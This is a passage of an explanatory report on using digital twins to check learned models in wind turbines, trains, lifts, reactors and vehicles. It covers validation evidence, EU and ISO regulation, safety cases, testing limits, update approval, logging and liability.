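*Diagnostic Digital Twin for Anomaly Detection in Floating Offshore Wind Energy* (Stadtmann and Rasheed, 2024) describes a digital twin built for Zefyros, a Norwegian research turbine that was the first full-scale turbine to float offshore. The twin uses a separate neural network to estimate what each of six temperatures should be in normal running, including those of the gearbox oil, the shaft bearing and the generator. If a sensor reading is too far from the estimate, the software sends a warning by text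 message.

The researchers trained the networks on about seven months of data and tested them on the other five months of the year. The software flagged an anomaly hours before a failure. That helps a maintenance crew, who may need a boat and good weather to reach the turbine, but a check on a steering command has to work in milliseconds. The learned model was also used here as the reference for checking the turbine, rather than being the thing checked.

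The alarm threshold is 1.2 times the largest squared error in normal running. If the largest error was 5 degrees, the alarm would sound at an error of about 5.5 degrees. This should keep false alarms rare, but a single odd reading in the training data can permanently raise the threshold. The researchers also had to assume that the training data contained no early signs of a fault, although they note that such signs can appear months before a failure.

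Each network's inputs include the temperature it estimates. If the gearbox oil were at 70°C when the other readings suggested 60°C, a network that copied its input would return 70°C, and the residual would be zero. Stadtmann and Rasheed found that their networks consistently relied on combinations of readings. A retrained network might copy its input, so engineers would have to test for this after every update.

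A fault could also go unnoticed after a shutdown. A stopped turbine cools, so its temperatures look abnormal until it warms up again. The software therefore labels every anomaly after a fault as reheating until all the errors fall below a second, lower limit. If a repair failed and the bearing kept running hot, the software could go on labelling the problem as reheating.

Stadtmann and Rasheed judge whether an early warning was luck by calculating how likely a random alarm would be to come as close to a fault. For example, if the five months of test data contained three long faults and the alarm came five hours before one of them, only 15 of about 3,500 hours would be that close to a long fault. One random alarm would then have a 0.4% chance of coming that close. With 20 random alarms, the chance that at least one would do so is about 8%. An early warning is therefore convincing only if the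 total number of alarms is small.

### Trains and lifts

Xu, Ali and colleagues (2023), in *KDDT*, studied the data network on trains made by Alstom, which employs two of the co-authors. When this network loses data packets, some signals momentarily drop to zero. The train's software uses axle speeds to help determine whether the train is standing still, and the door controls depend on the result. A false zero could therefore be dangerous, although the brakes provide a separate standstill signal.

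The twin is a neural network that predicts the next packet. A second network combines the twin's internal state with the actual packet to detect packet loss. Without the twin, the F1 score, which falls with both missed detections and false alarms, dropped from 0.93 to 0.81 on one day's data and from 0.92 to 0.79 on another's.

With the twin, the software found all 143 incidents in the test data. For an incident of average length, it first made a correct detection after about 16 milliseconds on the first day and 75 milliseconds on the second. However, the data covered only 20 minutes of one evening and seven minutes of the next morning, and the researchers used a fifth of it for testing.

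Alstom's engineers had picked those periods because packet loss was frequent. About 27% of the first day's test packets were abnormal, and the published scores imply that the software wrongly flagged about 2.7% of the normal ones. If only one packet in 1,000 were abnormal in normal operation and the error rates stayed the same, only about 3% of the flagged packets would be abnormal, far below the published precision of 93%.

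The engineers also labelled the incidents by hand. If they and the software both overlooked an incident, it counted as normal traffic.

Some studies of industrial systems use simulated data instead of data from equipment in service. *Pretrain, Prompt, and Transfer* (2023) describes a twin for lifts made by Orona, but its 62 lift datasets come from a commercial simulator. The twin predicts how long a passenger will wait, so a wrong prediction is unlikely to be a safety problem. The study is more relevant for its method of updating the twin when the traffic changes or when Orona changes the dispatcher, the software that assigns lifts to passengers. New software can make a twin outdated overnight, even if the equipment has not worn. In the least favourable lift test, the new update method reduced the prediction error by about 5% compared with an earlier one. The researchers also predicted the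 time to a collision between vehicles, again with simulated data.

In *Digital Twin-based Anomaly Detection with Curriculum Learning in Cyber-physical Systems*, Xu, Ali and Yue (2023) used five public datasets, including recordings from the SWaT water-treatment testbed. Training the detector on easy examples before hard ones improved its F1 score by roughly 1% to 3%. The data came from testbeds and competitions, so the results don't establish how the method would perform in a plant that supplies customers.

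*Safety Monitoring for Future Train Control Systems* (2026), a proposal for railways, comes closer to a safety check. It recommends a cloud-based monitor that uses digital twins to supervise train control, and argues that railways will soon need extra supervision because of cyberattacks and the complexity of driverless trains. The proposal is based on existing technology and theory, not on a field trial. A cloud-based monitor would need a rule for what the train does when the connection drops.

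### Nuclear reactors

According to *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin*, much of the proposed work on nuclear digital twins is still conceptual or limited to tests outside the nuclear field, and researchers have validated only a few twins in operating reactors. One of these is at PUR-1, a reactor at Purdue University. The reactor is licensed to run with fully digital instruments and controls, which should make it easier to connect to a twin than a plant with analogue equipment.

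*Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (2026) uses a digital twin to forecast clogging, a maintenance problem in the steam generators of power reactors. An inspection can later show whether the forecast was right. A check on a control command can rarely be verified as clearly, because once the command is blocked, no one can see what it would have done.

### A twin that helps decide which parts to accept

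The automotive supplier ZF uses a digital twin in final product testing at its commercial-vehicle plant in Wrocław, Poland. In Evertiq's *Digital twins in the automotive industry*, a trade-press interview from June 2026, simulation group leader Krzysztof Hyzopski says engineers built the model from hundreds of combinations of critical parameters, some of them outside the permitted tolerances. If a delivered part is slightly out of specification, the model predicts whether the finished product will still work, so ZF can keep some parts it might otherwise have sent back.

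This twin informs a decision that people make before the product is in use. It does not supervise a learned model, and it seems to represent a type of product rather than one particular unit. ZF uses learned models mainly to fill gaps where physical simulation is not accurate enough, and Hyzopski says that engineers must confirm the results in reality.

ZF hopes to save time by skipping physical tests, since a durability test can take months. But skipping a test also removes a chance to discover that the model is wrong, and the interview gives no error rate.

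The table compares the cases by how much they could reveal about a twin's mistakes.

| Source | Recalibration | Reported detections | Which misses could come to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stadtmann and Rasheed | None during the test | An anomaly hours before a failure | Faults that stopped the turbine |
| Xu and colleagues | None during the test | All 143 labelled incidents | Incidents that engineers had labelled |
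| *Pretrain, Prompt, and Transfer* | After simulated changes to traffic or software | None, as it predicts times | All, because the simulator supplies the true times |
| Evertiq | No figure given | No figure given | Parts that later failed a test or broke in use |

The only complete record of errors comes from a simulator. Neither the turbine study nor the train study tracked a digital twin through years of wear, repairs and recalibration, when drift would matter most.

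### How engineers validate their twins

Muctadir, Manrique Negrin and colleagues (2023), in *Current Trends in Digital Twin Development, Maintenance, and Operation*, interviewed 19 people who work on twins of complex industrial systems, ten from industry and nine from universities. Eighteen validated their twins. The most common method, described by 13 of them, was to compare the twin's behaviour with that of the real system. Some overlaid graphs or 3D animations of the two and looked for differences.

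In predictive maintenance, engineers check a prediction by waiting to see whether it comes true, which works only if nobody acts on the prediction. If the twin predicts that a bearing will fail and a technician replaces it, nobody learns whether it would have failed.

Three interviewees used formal methods, which prove mathematically that a model follows its specification. A system can have too many possible states for such a proof, so one engineer's team checked recurring patterns of behaviour instead of the whole system. Another three interviewees discussed continuous validation, in which engineers rerun tests whenever the twin changes.

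Both the measurements and the twin were uncertain. Two interviewees considered the measurements unreliable because of faulty equipment, measurement errors or wrong interpretations. Two from industry said that a twin is much harder to validate than the real system because it has too many parameters to test them all. Two academics asked how to measure a twin's quality. Without an agreed figure for the twin's error, engineers cannot calculate the scaled residual that a check depends on.

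How data reached the twin also varied. Three interviewees had worked on twins with no direct connection to the machine, so people transferred the data by hand. Manual transfer may be good enough for planning maintenance but would be far too slow for checking a controller.

Muctadir and colleagues interviewed 19 people between September 2021 and February 2022, finding most of them through their own contacts in a Dutch industrial region. The answers show what some engineers do, but a sample this small, chosen this way, cannot show how common each practice is.

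### Alarms without a cause

A broader review confirms that validation usually stops once a twin is in use. Lucio, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Validation of Digital Twins*, selected 25 core studies, about ten of which propose a specific way to monitor a model's accuracy during operation. They also cite an earlier review of more than 70 applications, only one of which included periodic evaluation after the twin went into use.

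Most of the monitoring methods can show that the twin and the machine disagree, but not why. One method tracks the twin's accuracy with a classifier and a control chart, using an alarm limit of three standard deviations, but its developers could not identify which variable had caused an alarm. Lucio and colleagues warn that people tend to ignore alarms that give them nothing to act on.

They suggest using one combined test to detect a problem and a separate chart for each quantity to locate it. The separate charts help when one residual is much larger than the others, but less when only the combination is unusual, as in the earlier example of the car ahead, because every chart would look normal.

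Another suggestion is to calculate how much each input contributed to an alarm, as Stadtmann and Rasheed do for the wind turbine with a method called SHAP. If the bearing temperature dominates the network's estimate of that temperature, the software attributes the anomaly to the bearing signal. A technician still has to check whether the bearing is hot or its sensor is faulty.

Most of the studies in the review relied on simulations or laboratory experiments, and some set their thresholds by trial and error. None explicitly reported a false-alarm rate or tested how sensitive its method was to noise. Without false-alarm rates, nobody can tell whether a method that detects more deviations is better or just has a lower threshold.

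### Why the absence of reported failures proves little

A company has good reason to publish when its twin catches a fault, but little reason when the twin misses one. Reporting a near miss could worry customers, help competitors or lead to legal claims.

A lack of published failures is very weak evidence that checking a learned model against a digital twin works. Suppose 100 plants use such a check, and it fails badly at ten of them. If each of those ten has a 1% chance of publishing the failure, there is a 90% chance that no report appears. If the check had worked at all 100 plants, there would be no failure reports either, so their absence is almost as likely in the first case as in the second.

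Some published successes come from test data selected to include problems. Stadtmann and Rasheed divided their data so that the few long shutdowns caused by faults fell in the test period, and Alstom's engineers chose periods with frequent packet loss. Both choices were sensible, because a detector can't be tested without events to detect, but the results don't show how the software would perform in an ordinary month.

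Many missed errors go unnoticed even inside the company. If a learned model overstates a tank's level and the twin fails to flag the error, nothing happens unless the tank is nearly empty. If, for example, one missed error in 50 leads to an incident that somebody notices, a plant with no such incidents in a year could still have had as many as 150 missed errors, at the 95% confidence level.

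## What regulators and standards would need to see

None of the main laws and standards for cars and industrial machines specifies how accurate a digital twin must be before it can overrule a learned model. Manufacturers also have few service records to cite, so they have to base their argument on rules written for AI systems, machine controls and simulations.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include learned models that act as safety components in the supply of water, gas or electricity, or in products such as lifts that need an outside assessment before sale. Their providers must manage the systems' risks throughout their life, keep logs, monitor them after sale and report serious incidents.

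The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties. According to its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, one reason was that standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates depend on where the learned model is used.

| Where the learned model works | Which law imposes the AI duties | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Water, gas or electricity supply | AI Act directly | 2 December 2027 |
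| Lifts and pressure equipment that need outside assessment | AI Act directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Industrial machines | Machinery Regulation, after an amendment that the Commission has yet to adopt | By 2 August 2028 |
| Cars and aircraft | Vehicle and aviation rules, whose future versions must take the AI Act's requirements into account | No fixed date |

If a system is already on sale when the duties start, the duties apply only after a significant change to its design. Redesigning the twin could count as such a change if the twin is part of the system.

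Some passages of the EU AI Act describe measures similar to digital twins and runtime monitors, though the Act names neither. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's site, sets a robustness rule that providers may meet with redundant technology, including backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, an explanatory passage on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's site, gives the example of a mechanism that safely interrupts a system when anomalies occur or the system operates outside "certain predetermined boundaries". A digital twin could provide either measure, but the Act doesn't require one.

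Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning after sale. Their developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A twin that updates itself from the network it monitors could create such a loop.

The twin may itself be a high-risk system. The Omnibus defines a safety component partly by its purpose of preventing or reducing risks to people or property, and a twin that can stop a machine has that purpose. To be high-risk, the twin would also have to be an AI system. Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, criticise the Act's definition of AI as so broad that it could include any sufficiently complex set of rules. A neural twin is clearly an AI system under that definition, but a Kalman filter built from textbook equations is less clearly one.

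Manufacturers usually settle such questions by following a harmonised standard, because the law then presumes that they comply. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, standards bodies had published only one such standard for the Act. It covers quality management, so nobody can yet use a harmonised standard to show that a check is robust enough.

### Machinery

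The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-safety body EUROGIP, explains that the Omnibus makes the regulation the main law for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until the Commission adds the AI duties to the regulation, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, once those exist.

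Social Europe's opinion article *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers* argues that the delay leaves machines without AI-specific rules until 2028. It does leave a gap on matters such as the quality of training data, but the Machinery Regulation already has some rules on learning systems. It requires an outside assessment of safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It also requires the controls to keep such machines within a defined task and movement space. A twin could help with the second requirement by simulating each movement of a robot arm before the arm moves, although the Regulation does not mention twins.

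### Rules and standards for road vehicles

The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles let a manufacturer submit simulation results as evidence if it shows that the simulation is credible. Assessors look at what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how well trained its users are, and whether the simulation suits the intended conditions.

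The credibility assessment covers simulations that engineers run before approval, so regulators would also need evidence that a twin checking a learned model stays synchronised with the physical system and finishes its checks in time.

The international standard that applies depends on the cause of the danger. If a car fails to brake for a pedestrian because a radar or memory chip has broken, ISO 26262 applies. ISO 21448 applies if everything worked as designed but the camera network could not recognise a pedestrian in a long coat. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the training data and testing behind that network.

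| Standard | Subject | What it offers for a twin-based check |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 (2018) | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | Lists plausibility checks against a reference model among the ways to detect software errors |
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Functions that work as designed but not well enough | Monitoring in the field to find unforeseen hazards |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Monitoring of the AI's performance throughout its life |
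| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI and functional safety in any industry | Guidance on using conventional safety functions to supervise equipment that AI controls |

All four therefore allow some kind of monitoring, but none sets requirements specific to digital twins. The last is a technical report, so it offers guidance and can't be used for certification.

Nolte and colleagues, who include engineers from Mercedes-Benz and MAN, identify two gaps in ISO/PAS 8800. The standard requires the AI's requirements to be linked to safety requirements for the whole vehicle, which it assumes already exist, but it gives no method for linking them. It also leaves models that learn during operation to unspecified "other requirements".

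### Nuclear and aviation regulators

Nuclear and aviation authorities have gone further towards an independent check, mostly in non-binding documents. *GURU*, a 2026 paper from the US company MSBAI, summarises several of them. In 2024 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assessed gaps in its rules for AI. It expected physics-based models in roles that matter for safety, and listed dangers such as rare inputs and the lack of a known right answer to test against. The Commission has also published research on digital twins for reactors. In aviation, European and US authorities have issued concept papers and roadmaps in which an independently designed monitor checks the output of a learned component.

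The paper's abstract claims that guidance in these fields "now requires this pattern". The main text is more qualified, describing a gap assessment, a proposed rule, a policy memo, concept papers and an unfinished standard, which together are "not one certification regime". MSBAI sells a system built on the pattern, so it has an interest in presenting these documents as agreed policy.

Some runtime monitoring has reached flight tests. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor for a camera network that looks for people below a landing air taxi, and relates it to recent European aviation guidance. Several smaller monitors each check one operating condition or look for unfamiliar inputs. They test whether the network is working in the conditions its designers intended, whereas a digital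 twin tests whether a particular output fits the machine's behaviour. The network could still miss a person under the intended conditions without triggering a monitor.

### The claims a safety case would need

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. The safety case for a twin that checks a learned model would need to support at least five claims.

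| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The twin is accurate enough within a stated validity domain | Errors measured with instruments that play no part in updating the twin, for each range of speed, load and wear |
| The twin is independent of the learned model | A list of every shared sensor, clock, power supply, dataset and design assumption, and tests that make each one fail |
| The check detects dangerous errors in time | Detection times for planted errors and for the model's own errors, together with the false-alarm rate |
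| The fallback is safe | Tests that trigger it in all operating conditions, including at the worst possible moment |
| The system notices when synchronisation is lost | Tests with cut links, repeated messages, wrong clocks and biased sensors |

The accuracy required of the twin has to be derived from the hazard. Suppose a car can brake safely as long as its estimate of the gap ahead is no more than 2 m too long, and the check accepts differences of up to 1.5 m between that estimate and the twin's. The twin's own error must then stay below 0.5 m, because it can add to the accepted difference.

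A manufacturer would have to define that figure carefully, because the National Academies found no standardised quality assurance for twins that would allow comparisons between organisations. One company may use "accurate to 0.5 m" to mean the average error on dry roads, while another may mean a limit met by 99.9% of readings in all weather. The Academies also consider it critical to document where data came from and how good they were. An assessor who knows each sensor's age can better judge a disagreement between a sensor and the twin, because the error is more likely to be in the twin if the sensor is new.

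Independence covers data, sensors and design. Running two identical copies of a twin on separate computers protects against a computer failure, but both copies contain the same programming errors. *GURU* cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main concern is software faults common to all copies and the established defence is to use systems with different designs.

The third claim needs a deadline. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a parked lorry. When the lorry is 40 m away, the car's network starts to report a much greater distance. The car needs 25 m to stop, so it has 15 m, or 0.75 seconds, to spare. If the brakes take 0.3 seconds to build up pressure, the check has 0.45 seconds to detect the error, or about four readings at ten a second. A cumulative-sum test that needs a second would be too slow, even if it eventually caught every error.

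The fallback has to be safe even when a false alarm triggers it. If false alarms cause one emergency stop every 1,000 hours, and one such stop in 10,000 leads to a crash, the check causes one crash every 10 million hours. A safety case should subtract those crashes from the ones the check prevents.

For the last claim, a manufacturer can test a cut link and state, for example, that the twin stops acting as a reference within half a second of its last valid reading. A sensor whose bias grows slowly is harder to test for, because synchronisation can hide the bias. The safety case would have to state how large a bias could go unnoticed between calibrations and show that the car or plant is still safe with it.

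### What testing can prove

Test results put an upper limit on the failure rate, and for short tests that limit is high. If a system fails in a share *p* of runs, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at the 95% confidence level:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The simulated water plant had no violations in 50 runs with its twin. For that many runs, *p* is 5.8%, so the result cannot rule out a violation in one run out of 17. The runs totalled 25 hours, which is too short to rule out a violation about every eight hours.

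For continuous operation, the number of failure-free hours needed is about three divided by the failure rate. Showing that a system fails less than once per million hours therefore takes about 3 million hours, or 342 years for a single machine. A thousand machines running day and night could do it in about four months. One failure during the test raises the requirement to 4.7 million hours, and two raise it to 6.3 million.

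Testing the twin alone doesn't reduce the hours of testing needed. Suppose a network makes one dangerous error every 1,000 hours and the target is one undetected error per million hours. The twin can then miss at most one error in 1,000. To show this, it would have to catch about 3,000 errors without missing any, and the network would take about 3 million hours to make that many.

Planting errors is much faster, since 3,000 of them take 50 hours at one a minute. But, as with the test rigs, the result covers only the kinds of error that were planted. If 1% of the network's real errors are of another kind and the twin misses all of those, it misses at least one error in 100, ten times what the target allows. Engineers would need evidence that such errors make up less than one in 1,000 of the total, which can come only from the errors the network itself makes.

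This is why assessors do not rely on test hours alone. Nolte and colleagues cite the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who argues that in traditional engineering, a rigorous design process gives good reason to believe that a system is safe, and testing then confirms or refutes that belief. He says machine learning breaks this arrangement because engineers cannot trace a network's behaviour to a design they understand. Nolte and colleagues reply that unpredictable surroundings cause much of the trouble for conventional software too.

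Engineers can verify a twin more rigorously when it is based on simple physics. For a water tank, they can inspect the equations, prove some of their properties, and use tests to look for mistakes in the proof's assumptions. They can't do this for a model of how pedestrians behave, so the case for relying on a twin is much stronger for a tank than for a busy street.

### Which safety level the twin has to meet

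ISO 26262 assigns each safety requirement a level from A to D according to how severe, likely and controllable the hazard is. Level D requires the strictest development process and the lowest rate of hardware faults. It is hard to show that a neural network meets level D because many of the required reviews are designed for code that people can read.

The standard allows engineers to split a requirement between two sufficiently independent elements. They can build both to level B, for instance, or build one to level D and leave the other without a safety level. The second arrangement is attractive for a learned model because the monitor has to meet the whole safety requirement. But if the monitor depends on a twin, everything the twin needs to give a correct answer has to support level D, including its sensors, computer and the software that updates it.

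Many existing twins would fail at this point because they run on ordinary servers with general-purpose operating systems and receive data over networks not designed for safety. If the twin also contains a neural network, the manufacturer has to make the same argument for the twin that it could not make for the original model.

Data links are the easiest part to fix. Industrial safety networks often send messages over ordinary cables or radio. The devices at each end add a checksum, a counter and a time limit to every message so that they can detect data that have changed, gone missing or arrived late. If the link is unreliable, the system then loses data, which the fallback can handle, instead of producing a wrong answer.

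A cloud service that is available 99.9% of the time is down for almost nine hours a year. A plant could run on its fallback for that long, but a car that pulled over whenever it lost its connection would soon annoy its owner and might stop somewhere dangerous.

Checksums don't protect against a wrong calculation. If a faulty server computes a safe distance of 9 m instead of 22 m and attaches a correct checksum, the car will accept the message. It is probably best to keep a small, fixed check on a qualified computer in the car and use the cloud only to fit parameters. The car's software can check each new parameter and reject any value outside approved limits, which limits the harm a cloud error can do.

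### When the twin changes after approval

An assessor who approves a twin in January has examined one set of equations and parameters. To stay accurate, the twin may update its estimates of mass, friction and wear hundreds of times by June, and these updates make it different from the version the assessor approved.

This problem arises when the software changes the twin's parameters, equations or network weights, because the twin will then respond differently to the same readings. Correcting the twin's state, such as a car's estimated speed, doesn't raise it.

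The simplest option is a **frozen twin**, in which everything except the state is fixed. The approved twin and the twin in service are then identical, engineers can repeat any test, and hours of experience keep adding up. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), written by a working group with members from Airbus, Renault and the French railways, takes a similar position on learned models. It considers only models that finish learning before they enter service, and calls this restriction reasonable and pragmatic for certification.

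A frozen twin works well if the machine varies little. In the van example, the tyre radius falls from 0.340 to 0.334 m as the tyres wear. If engineers freeze the radius at the midpoint, 0.337 m, the twin's speed is wrong by at most about 0.27 m/s at 30 m/s. Raising the alarm limit from 0.6 to 0.9 m/s would cover that error.

A digital twin with fixed parameters works badly as a check if the machine varies a lot. If a van weighs 2,000 kg empty and 3,000 kg loaded, an engine force of 4,000 N accelerates it at 2.0 m/s² when empty and 1.3 m/s² when loaded. A twin that assumes a fixed mass of 2,500 kg predicts 1.6 m/s² in both cases. To accept both correct values, the check would need a tolerance of about a quarter of the prediction, so it would miss many of the errors it is supposed to catch.

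**Updates within approved limits.** The manufacturer can instead ask the assessor to approve a range of changes in advance. The AI Act offers a legal basis for this. *Article 43*, as presented on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's website, requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a substantial modification, but makes an exception for systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. The original assessment must also have covered those changes, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page.

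For the van, the plan might allow a tyre radius between 0.330 and 0.342 m and a change of at most 0.5 mm between services. It could require each new value to pass a test against a sensor not used in the update, and require the software to keep the old value in case the new one is wrong. *Trans-Domain Digital Twin* also lists bounded adaptation, version control and records of data sources among the requirements for future twins, but it is a concept paper that reports no trial.

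Limits alone do not make the twin accurate. If the safety case relied only on the stored radius being within the approved range, the stored value could be 0.342 m when the true one was 0.330 m. The speed would then be wrong by 1.1 m/s at 30 m/s, four times the error of the frozen twin. To show that updating the radius is more accurate than freezing it, the manufacturer has to show that the update method keeps the stored value close to the true one. If it stays within 1 mm, the speed error is only about 0.09 m/s. The approved range is then a second safeguard that limits the error if the update goes wrong.

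The assessor also has to know that the check works throughout the approved range. Five parameters give 32 combinations of highest and lowest values to test, and 20 give more than a million. The worst case may also lie between those extremes. A neural network has even more weights, and they have no physical range, so engineers would have to limit how far the network's outputs may change on a fixed set of test cases, which gives no assurance about other cases.

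The legal exception may not fit either. Lawmakers wrote it for AI systems that continue to learn, but here the learned model may be frozen while a physical twin beside it adapts. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, discusses when an evolving system counts as substantially modified. The *Robustness guideline* from AESIA, the Spanish AI supervisor, has a section on how systems that keep learning can degrade.

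**Requiring a new approval after each change** gives the assessor the most control, and it is the right option for a change that nobody foresaw. Recital 128 gives a new operating system and a new software architecture as examples of changes that should lead to a new assessment. Adding equations for a trailer to the van's twin seems comparable.

If every change needs approval, though, the twin will often be out of date. Tyres keep wearing while an update awaits approval, and an operator who faces a fee and a delay has a reason to postpone the update. Approval could also delay the correction of a dangerous error. The process may be quicker than this suggests, because the AI Act lets the provider of a system for water supply carry out the assessment itself, but self-assessment removes the outside review that makes re-approval attractive.

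| Option | Main advantage | Main weakness | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen parameters | The approved twin is the one in use | Tolerance must cover all wear and loading | Machines that vary little |
| Updates within approved limits | Follows wear without a new approval | Needs proof that the update method is accurate | A few physical parameters with known ranges |
| New approval after each change | Covers changes nobody foresaw | The twin is out of date while it waits | New equations, networks or sensors |

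The limits of testing also affect the choice. If 1,000 machines share a twin that is updated every week, each version collects 168,000 hours of service. Even with no failures, those hours can only rule out failure rates above one in 56,000 hours, which is about 18 times the target of one in a million hours. If each machine's twin adjusts itself weekly, each version collects just 168 hours.

Operating hours accumulated across different versions of a twin can still count as evidence if the manufacturer tests the update method rather than each version. The method and its limits must stay fixed, and the machines that logged the hours must have operated under the conditions that future machines will face. Hours from a twin that can change its own update rules or equations can't be counted this way, because its method isn't fixed.

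For most cars and plants, it seems best for the manufacturer to freeze the equations and the update method, let a few physical parameters change within approved limits, and seek new approval for any other change.

### Giving the final decision to physics

*GURU* proposes a stricter arrangement than the usual one, in which the machine acts on a learned model's output unless the digital twin rejects it. In MSBAI's system, learned models can only propose actions. Explicit rules check each proposal against hard limits, and a validated physical model must confirm it before the system acts on it. The rules reject any proposal that breaks even one limit, however good it is otherwise.

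The two arrangements differ most when the digital twin is unavailable. If the twin can only veto actions and it loses its data, the learned model's output goes through unless engineers have added a rule to stop it. A system that requires the twin to confirm every action blocks the action automatically when no confirmation arrives.

This proposal also simplifies the integrity question, because the assessor can concentrate on the rules, the physical model and the equipment they run on, and the company can retrain the learned model without changing what the system is permitted to do. However, retraining could increase the number of unsafe outputs that the physical model wrongly accepts, as the simulated driving experiments showed, so somebody would still have to test the combined system.

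The evidence for the proposal comes mainly from setting up airflow simulations and assessing collision risks in orbit. Orbits suit the approach unusually well because the laws of motion are well known. MSBAI does not claim that the two applications are equally mature as demonstrations for certification, and several parts of its planned reactor twin are still research goals.

A validated physics model can predict whether a braking command will stop a car in time, but it can't identify the object ahead. Physics models can therefore be the final authority on how vehicles move and how tanks, motors and batteries behave, but not on what an object is.

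Even a simple physics model needs current parameters, such as tyre grip. Giving that model authority over the machine-learning output reduces the number of parameters that can change, but updates still need approval.

### Logs

*Social Europe* describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The emergency brake doesn't engage, and the driver brakes just in time. The vehicle has no record that could show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. If a digital twin were added, it would be another possible cause of such a failure.

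To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs the learned model's output, the twin's prediction, the uncertainty of each, the threshold and the action that followed. The log should also record the twin's version and parameters at the time, because the twin may have changed since. Logging 50 four-byte numbers ten times a second takes about 7 MB an hour, or roughly 32 GB for six months of continuous running, which is cheap to store.

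Engineers can tell from those numbers that the two sources disagreed, but often not which was right. To find out, they need the raw camera or radar data, which are far larger. A vehicle could save these data only for the seconds around each alarm, but the log would then contain no raw data on the errors that the check missed. If the vehicle also saved a random sample of periods without alarms, engineers might find some of those errors.

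The law already requires some records. The AI Act requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The Machinery Regulation requires certain safety software to record data on its decisions. That data must be kept for a year, and a history of software versions for five years. UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires a car to record events such as the system switching on or off or starting an emergency manoeuvre. An investigator could learn from such a record that the car braked, but might not learn that a twin had overruled the network.

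The Machinery Regulation's records exist so that authorities can check whether the machine complies with the law. The forklift driver or a safety representative, whose needs *Social Europe* emphasises, would not automatically have access to them.

### Who answers for a wrong override

A digital twin used as a safety check can cause an injury even when the learned model is right. Suppose the forklift's network correctly reports a clear aisle, but its twin is using an old position for another vehicle. The twin predicts a collision and brakes hard, and the load falls on a worker.

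In the EU, the manufacturer would be the first to answer for a twin's wrong override. Under the new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, software counts as a product. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A single wrong override might not make a twin defective, since every check sometimes raises a false alarm, but braking because of data several seconds old probably would. The manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by a later update, if it controlled the update.

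The company that supplied the twin may also be liable, because the directive covers defective components, which can include a cloud service that the forklift needs for its functions. The injured worker could claim the full amount from either company, and the two would then have to divide the cost. If the forklift's owner skipped a required calibration, national law may make the owner share the responsibility. An owner who alters the twin in a way the manufacturer did not plan, and thereby creates a new hazard, may take on the manufacturer's duties under the Machinery Regulation.

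If a wrong override only stops production, who pays would depend on the contract between the companies, because the directive covers injury and some private losses but not a factory's lost output.

Logs can determine the outcome of such a case because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and presume the product was defective if the company refuses. A manufacturer with a complete log can show that its twin followed its specification, or that a supplier's data arrived late. The AI Act helps by requiring companies that supply parts of a high-risk system to agree in writing on the information and technical access they will provide, and the Omnibus added fines for breaking that rule.

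Liability can also influence where engineers set the alarm threshold. An investigator can trace a wrong override to the twin, but may blame a missed error on the network that made it. A company that supplies only the twin therefore has a reason to set the threshold high, so that its product rarely intervenes. A manufacturer liable for the whole vehicle has less reason to favour one kind of mistake, and it can protect itself by specifying maximum rates for both false alarms and missed errors in the supplier's contract.
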